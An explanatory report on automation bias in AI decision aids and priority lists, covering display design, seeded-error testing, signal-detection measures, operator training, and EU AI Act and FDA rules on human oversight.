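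The table is the most useful part for exposing a wrong diagnosis. It compares plant readings with the procedure's conditions, so it does not depend on the AI's reasons. If the AI suggests a leak but the readings don't meet the conditions for the leak procedure, the operator can see the conflict without repeating the diagnosis. The table can't catch every error, because two faults may meet some of the same conditions and a faulty sensor may feed wrong readings to both the AI and the table.

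The display also checks for faulty sensors but shows the results only when it finds a fault. Operators could mistake a blank space for proof that all the sensors work, even if the check itself has failed. A line such as "42 of 45 sensors checked, no fault found" would avoid this. Cho and Lee acknowledge that AI models can behave unpredictably in situations outside their training data, and that simulator data differ from real plant data. But none of the display's seven areas warns operators when the current situation is outside the AI's training data.

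No one has yet tested whether operators show automation bias when using the display. Cho and Lee plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure operators' awareness of the situation, response time and diagnostic accuracy. Those measures would reveal automation bias only if the test included wrong diagnoses and the researchers analysed them separately.

VIPER (Visualization for PrEdictive maintenance Recommendation) is a maintenance tool from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. It combines different kinds of plant data, work orders and reports of past problems to help staff judge the health of equipment and diagnose faults. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) discusses adding a chat window in which a language model would explain VIPER's results and answer questions about the plant.

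A chat window suits people who don't understand machine learning, because they can ask for as much detail as they need. But an engineer who doesn't suspect a loose sensor won't ask about one. Yamani and colleagues point out that the language model could also invent an answer. They suggest having it check its answers against documents such as condition reports, but warn that the extra material could make important messages easy to miss.

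Their paper reviews research on trust but does not report any test of automation bias with VIPER or the chat window. The team was running experiments on whether colour-coding the language model's confidence changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. The paper treats trust partly as a way to speed up adoption, which is understandable for an industry that wants to cut costs. But engineers could quickly adopt the chat window and trust it highly without catching any of its mistakes.

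### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical way to prevent people from following a wrong recommendation is to give no recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, note that studies of transparency have usually combined extra information with a recommendation, and that the recommendation may itself promote automation bias. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The system identifies the plausible options and offers evidence for and against each, and the person decides which to investigate. A doctor would see the evidence for and against diseases A and C, instead of a message that the patient has A.

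Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested part of this idea with 375 people in Germany. Each estimated the chance that four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. The study scored each estimate as

(p − o)²

where p is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The AI alone scored 0.178.

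| What participants saw | Average score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative design, in the last row, had the worst average score, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small one. It also compared overall scores, not scores on the cases where the AI was misleading, so it does not show whether the design reduces automation bias.

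Only 63% of participants in the evaluative group opened both sides of the evidence for all four individuals, even though it was one click away. When asked how they had decided, they named an average of 1.6 of the individuals' characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. They may have relied on the system's selection of facts even though it never recommended an answer.

Software produced the evidence by splitting the AI's inputs into those that raised its estimate and those that lowered it. This is the first kind of explanation, arranged in two columns, and it can't include a fact that the AI never had. In the pump example, it could list normal temperature as evidence against a worn bearing only if temperature was one of the AI's inputs, and it could not mention the technician's visit.

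The idea worked better in another 2024 experiment, by Thao Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high. They made better decisions when they were given evidence for and against each option than when they were given a recommendation, and they took no more time. Le's participants saw some of the evidence from the start and had only six features to consider, which may have made the evidence easier to use. Together, the two results suggest that the approach can work, but that leaving out the recommendation is not enough by itself.

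Ranking the options can also undo the benefit of showing several. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases. Some worked alone, while others saw one of three outputs from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a small priority list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.

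When the top diagnosis on GPT-4's list of five was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its justification was correct. They followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when GPT-4 gave only one, and in 30% when it gave step-by-step reasoning. Perhaps they followed the list more often because it looked as though GPT-4 had already compared the possibilities for them.

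The step-by-step group was the most accurate overall, 12 points above radiologists working alone. Part of this advantage came from GPT-4, which was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases where the formats were equally right or wrong. The cases GPT-4 got wrong also differed between formats, so the gap in how often radiologists followed wrong advice may partly reflect how hard those cases were.

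A priority list always recommends something, because its order implies where operators should start. But once an operator opens a case, the designer can show evidence for and against the hazard instead of a recommended action. That evidence has to include information from outside the model.

### What an explanation needs to expose a wrong priority

An explanation can make a check more worthwhile by reducing the time or effort it takes or by making it more likely to reveal a mistake, as the route did in the large mazes. It can also help the operator better estimate p, the chance that this particular priority is wrong.

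To do that, the explanation has to look different when the priority is wrong. If E is what the screen shows, the operator's new estimate p′ should be

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × P(E if wrong) / P(E if right)

Suppose one in ten of the monitoring system's alerts is wrong. If a list of the main inputs looks equally convincing for right and wrong alerts, the chance that an alert is wrong stays at 10% after the operator reads it. Now suppose the screen also compares vibration with bearing temperature, and the two conflict for 60% of wrong alerts but only 5% of right ones. A conflict then raises the chance that the alert is wrong to about 57%, and no conflict lowers it to about 4.5%.

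Out of 100 alerts, this comparison would flag a conflict in six of the ten wrong ones and four or five of the 90 right ones. An operator can look into ten or eleven conflicts far more easily than 100 alerts. The other four wrong alerts would show no conflict, so the display should list the comparisons it made instead of calling an alert "verified".

This leads to a rule for designers. A contextual explanation should show the strongest available fact that would be unlikely if the priority were right. It should state which information was missing, old or outside the system's experience. And it should offer a way to settle the doubt that takes less effort than judging the case from scratch. For pump 2, it could read:

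"The vibration sensor may be faulty. Its reading is up 40%, but temperature and motor current are normal. A technician refitted the sensor on Monday. The oil pressure reading is unavailable. Check vibration with a handheld meter before opening the pump."

Compare this with a more fluent explanation of the same alert:

"Vibration on pump 2 has risen 40% since Monday. This is a typical sign of bearing wear, and worn bearings caused most similar alerts in the past. Prompt inspection is recommended to avoid an unplanned shutdown."

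Every statement in the second version is true, but none gives a busy engineer a reason to suspect the sensor. A language model asked to justify a priority can usually find such reasons whether or not the priority is right. The explanation should therefore not change the operator's estimate of p, but it is likely to lower that estimate. Cohen and colleagues observed something similar when 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Then seeing an explanation left accuracy at 49% but raised average confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

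A fluent explanation is more dangerous for an item at the bottom of the list. Suppose the system ranks pump 3 low with the explanation "All five readings are within their normal range." The oil pressure sensor has failed, and the software has filled the gap with that sensor's usual value, as many systems do. The pump could be running without oil while the screen shows normal oil pressure. The explanation "Four readings normal, oil pressure unknown since Sunday" would be far more useful, though less reassuring.

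The warning that pump 3 is missing a reading has to appear on the list itself, because an operator may never open the pump's file. If the missing reading could change the decision, the designer should also move the pump into a separate group for checking.

None of these experiments tested a display that follows the whole rule, and the percentages for the temperature comparison are invented. A designer would have to measure the real percentages on past alerts whose causes are known. If conflicts are almost as common for correct alerts as for incorrect ones, the comparison doesn't belong on the screen.

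## Testing a display and monitoring it in service

A designer has to measure how many wrong priorities a display exposes, because the number depends on the system's errors, the operators and the pace of their work. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing, because automation bias, workload or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

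To test a display, the designer has operators work through cases that include some seeded errors and counts how many they catch. The main difficulty is making the result apply to ordinary work.

### Choosing the seeded errors

The best seeded errors are mistakes the system has actually made, like the 14 missed cancers in the British mammography study. The designer of a new system can collect such mistakes by running it on old cases with known outcomes.

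The test needs harmless cases that rank high and hazards that rank low. Testers may be tempted to leave out the low-ranked hazards, because including them requires a long list and enough time for operators to reach the bottom. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, looked only for commission errors when testing for automation bias, which it lists as a limitation.

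A low-ranked hazard is a fair test of a display only if the operator could have found evidence against its rank. In a mine survey, testers could use a low-ranked square where deminers later found mines and whose file included a farmer's report of an explosion. If nothing in the file contradicted the low score, testers would learn nothing about the display from a miss.

Errors are harder to plant when a language model writes the explanations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. When the researchers told the model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the error. They now let the model answer normally and have software insert the error afterwards. They also recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the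 errors, so that people can't do well by doubting everything. In a priority list, these would be correct alerts that look odd.

Too many seeded errors will make operators warier in a test than they are at work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report that 80% of students who had only heard that an aid might miss faults overlooked the first fault it missed, but only 22% overlooked the second. Each group had about ten students, but the drop is large. A designer should therefore start with a long run of correct priorities, seed few errors per operator and report each operator's first error separately, because it best represents what happens after months without a noticeable failure.

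### Operators, workload and comparisons

The test should compare the new display with the current one and with no priority list at all. Without the no-list comparison, the designer can't tell errors the list caused from cases that were hard anyway. If 30% of operators miss a hazard unaided and 50% miss it when the list ranks it low, the list accounts for 20 percentage points of the misses. When the same people use every display, the order of the displays should vary from person to person, which the British mammography study did not do.

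The participants should be people who will use the display at work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. In the West Point study, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, so testing only the public would have overstated the cadets' rate more than twofold. Testing novices could also make a display look safer than it is, because operators may check less after experience with dependable automation.

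The test should also match operators' normal workload. A surveyor who usually has two days for forty squares, alongside telephone calls and other duties, should have the same in the test. The designer should tell operators that the system can be wrong, as they would know at work, but not how many errors to expect.

A test should measure operators' decisions, because their stated trust does not show whether they rely on a system when they should. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. This lets researchers see when the advice changed someone's mind, but it also makes people think first, which can reduce over-reliance. The test should therefore show operators the ranking from the start if that is how they will see it at work.

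At the end of a session, the designer can hide a case that the operator has just decided and ask what the contradicting evidence showed, as Manzey and colleagues did. The answers help distinguish operators who did not take in the evidence from those who overruled it.

### Measures that count both kinds of mistake

The designer can calculate five measures from the record of decisions.

| Measure | Formula |
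|---|---|
| Omission rate | Low-ranked hazards that operators missed ÷ all seeded low-ranked hazards |
| Commission rate | Wrong alerts that operators acted on ÷ all seeded wrong alerts |
| Correct acceptance | Correct priorities that operators followed ÷ all correct priorities |
| Correct override | Wrong priorities that operators replaced with the right decision ÷ all wrong priorities |
| Time per case | Total working time ÷ number of cases decided |

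An operator can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so a test should count correct overrides separately from rejections. Peh and colleagues record the time taken but leave it out of their scores, because someone who passes on an AI's output without reading it will always be the fastest.

The commission rate can fall only because operators have become suspicious of everything, and this can look like success. Suppose a designer compares three displays for a system that raises 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are real hazards and 100 are false alarms.

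| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms that operators reject | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of real hazards that operators reject | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| False alarms acted on | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Real hazards rejected | 90 | 216 | 90 |

Displays B and C both cut the commission rate from 40% to 20%. But compared with A, operators using B make 20 fewer unnecessary responses and reject 126 more real hazards. This danger is realistic, because in the West Point study both cadets and the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

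Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, separates better judgement from greater suspicion. Peh and colleagues use it to score how well people check an AI's work. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong alerts that operators reject, F is the share of correct alerts that they reject, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Displays A and B both have a d′ of about 1.5, so operators are no better at recognising false alarms with B than with A. Display C has a d′ of 2.1, which is a real improvement.

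A second formula measures how readily operators object:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The lower the value, the more readily they reject alerts of either kind. It is 0.5 for A and −0.1 for B.

The formulas don't give a finite result when someone catches every error, because z is then infinite. Peh and colleagues add half to the number caught and one to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. The measures also assume that the evidence for right and wrong alerts follows normal curves with the same spread, so a designer should report the two raw rates as well.

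How suspicious operators ought to be depends on the costs. Ignoring the separate benefits of right decisions, Peh and colleagues' formula for the best threshold becomes

β = (P(right) / P(wrong)) × (cost of overriding a right priority / cost of following a wrong one)

An operator should override a priority when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear if the priority is wrong as if it is right. Suppose, as in the example on setting bands, that a site visit costs 50 units and missing a hazard costs 10,000. If there are nine real hazards for each false alarm, β for rejecting an alert is 9 × 10,000/50, or 1,800. For the 900 low-ranked records in the invented list, three of which were hazards, β for ordering a visit is 897/3 × 50/10,000, or about 1.5. The operator should therefore need very strong evidence to dismiss an alert but only weak evidence to look into a low-ranked record.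 A display that makes people equally sceptical of both will not achieve this, so the designer should score the top and bottom of the list separately.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the designer hopes that a new display will cut the commission rate from 40% to 20%. The usual aims are an 80% chance of detecting such a fall and, if the displays don't differ, a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction. The number of independent decisions on wrong alerts needed for each display is

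n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.2 and p is their average, 0.3. This gives 82.

Decisions by one operator are not independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If each operator makes m decisions and the correlation between them is r, the designer has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)r

With five decisions per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8 and the total rises to 148 decisions. The test then requires 30 operators for each display, or 60 in total if nobody uses both.

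Giving each operator more seeded errors has a limited benefit. With 20 errors per operator, the test would still need 20 operators for each display, and adding more errors could not reduce this below 17. The extra errors would also make operators warier.

The test has to include many correct priorities along with the errors. If an operator sees five wrong alerts and five hazards wrongly ranked low, the test needs 200 cases to keep the error rate at 5%. At forty squares every two days, a surveyor would need ten working days to finish. A designer who can't get that much time has to accept either fewer errors per operator or an unrealistically high error rate.

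Most organisations cannot detect smaller improvements. To detect a fall from 40% to 30%, the designer would need 129 operators for each display, each making five decisions. The grid tool GridOptions had eight users when researchers evaluated it. A small organisation's test will reveal only large failures unless each operator uses both displays, which removes most of the differences between people from the comparison, or the organisation pools its results with others.

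A perfect score in a small test is also weak evidence. If operators miss none of 30 seeded hazards, the true miss rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/30)

or 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299 cases without a miss. These figures again assume independent decisions. If six operators saw five hazards each, with the same correlation of 0.2, the upper limit would be roughly 16%.

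### What records from service can show

In service, nobody knows in advance which priorities are wrong, so managers can't calculate most of these measures directly. They often look at override rates instead, which are easy to collect but can be misleading. Suppose 10% of alerts are wrong. Operators who reject 60% of the wrong alerts and 10% of the right ones override 15% of all alerts. Operators who reject 15% of alerts at random have the same override rate.

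A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. A fall to almost zero may mean that operators have stopped checking or that an update has improved the system. A rise may mean that the system has got worse or that a new display has made people distrust it. Managers can learn more by checking the outcomes of a sample of overrides and acceptances.

Review times are also ambiguous, because an experienced operator can recognise a harmless record in seconds and another can leave a file open during a telephone call. A better sign is whether operators slow down when the evidence conflicts with the ranking, as students who caught a wrong diagnosis did in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. If operators spend no longer on these cases than on others, they may not be taking in the conflict.

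Neither record can reveal a hazard that ranked low and went unnoticed. Finding such hazards requires an audit of low-ranked cases. The auditor should choose cases at random and read them thoroughly, without knowing their exact rank or the operator's decision. The audit gives estimates of how many hazards the system ranks low and how many of those the operators catch.

Audits are slow to detect a change because hazards are rare at the bottom of a good list. Suppose the operator receives a new list each month with 900 low-ranked records, and the auditor checks 100 of them at random and recognizes every hazard among those. If the 900 records include three hazards, the audit will find none in about 70% of months. If conditions change and they include nine, it will still find none in about a third of months. Over six months, the auditor would expect to find two hazards if there are three per list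 and six if there are nine. One clean audit is therefore weak evidence that conditions haven't changed, and a manager who cancels audits because they rarely find anything removes the best way to notice a change.

### How habituation appears

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers how AI might change the review of nuclear safety documents. An AI tool that is right 95% of the time could do the most damage after staff have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. They may assume there is no problem when the tool flags nothing, lose the skills they need to review a document without it, or assume that a colleague has checked.

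Stein presents these as risks to prepare for, because few nuclear regulators have used such tools on a large scale. There is also little experimental evidence for a gradual decline, but the experiments by Manzey and colleagues lasted only hours. Monitoring over months and years would provide long-term evidence that laboratory experiments have not.

If habituation occurs, managers might see operators open fewer source records, spend less time on difficult cases and override the system less often, even though audits show that the system's error rate has not changed. Any one of these changes in behaviour could have a harmless explanation, such as operators learning which records matter.

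Stein recommends regular exercises in which staff review material manually. These are most useful if the organisation measured unaided performance before introducing the tool. Results below that baseline suggest that skills have faded. If operators do well without the list but miss seeded errors when they use it, they still have the skills but have stopped applying them. The organisation should repeat the seeded-error test after every major model update, because a new version may make different mistakes.

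Testers can also plant errors in live work, but this is riskier than using old cases because an operator who acts on a planted error could delay a real case. The software must therefore reveal each planted error before anyone acts on the operator's decision.

### Practising with failures

Training can complement a better display. Bahner and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey that compared two groups who used an automated aid to diagnose faults. Both groups knew that the aid could be wrong, but only one encountered wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but it did not check the system more often than the other group when the aid reported no fault.

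Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault, with 23 engineering students. During training, some students saw the aid miss two of ten faults, while the others received only a warning and saw it report all ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid correctly reported nine faults and then missed one. That fault was overlooked by 18% of the students who had practised with misses and 80% of those who had only been warned. The students who had practised with misses also opened more readings when the aid reported no fault, 19 a minute compared with 14 in the other group.

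The training did not help with wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test, the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and 17 of the 23 students accepted its diagnosis, with almost equal proportions in the two groups. Training for a priority list should therefore include both wrong alerts and hazards that rank low.

Among the students without this practice, misses fell from 80% to 22% once they had seen the aid fail, and the difference between the groups disappeared. Practice taught the other group that the aid could fail, without a fault going unreported in the test. This matters for priority lists because operators seldom learn of the low-ranked hazards they miss.

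Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible, since even the students who had practised with misses made errors. Both experiments were small, and in the one with misses the students took the test on the same day as the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Training may lead operators to check more often, but they still need a display that shows the contradicting evidence when they do.

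### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable these people "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias.

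The provider has the duty to enable awareness. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider mainly controls the design, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where staffing and other organisational conditions also influence it.

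Awareness is also a modest requirement, which a provider might try to meet with an on-screen warning. In Skitka's experiment, however, the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce, because many decisions have no known right answer that could be used to prove an operator was biased. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. A seeded-error test partly avoids the problem of proof because the right answers are known in advance.

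Even a willing provider can find the duty difficult to meet. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a checklist for software that scores and ranks job applicants. When such software relies on another company's language model, the software's provider remains responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information needed to demonstrate it.

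These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance. According to the law firm Garrigues, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission will instead write the high-risk requirements for machinery into the machinery rules.

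The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property. Software intended solely to improve efficiency or assist users does not qualify. A maintenance list sold as a way to save engineers time might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if engineers come to depend on it to find dangerous faults.

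The European Union has also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff develop it, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Practice with failures would be a sensible measure.

### US guidance on clinical decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed automation bias while deciding which software it regulates as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January that is not legally binding, sets out the FDA's position as of late 2026. Software for health professionals does not count as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must work with medical information, support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

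Mammography software and tools that triage scans remain devices because they analyse images. But Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, shows that a prioritised list of treatment options can qualify for the exemption.

The FDA considers automation bias under the criterion on independent review. It reasons that the bias increases when action is urgent, because the professional has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore can't meet the criterion. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from ordinary medical information, but if the tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device that the agency will oversee. The National Law Review notes that the FDA now also considers the level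 of automation under this criterion.

In its guidance, the FDA recommends telling users about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, and putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available. It adds that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review a recommendation independently. A test with only correct recommendations would not show this, because professionals who check carefully would get the same score as those who accept everything.

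The FDA may issue further guidance. In August 2026 it asked for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they reach the market (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.
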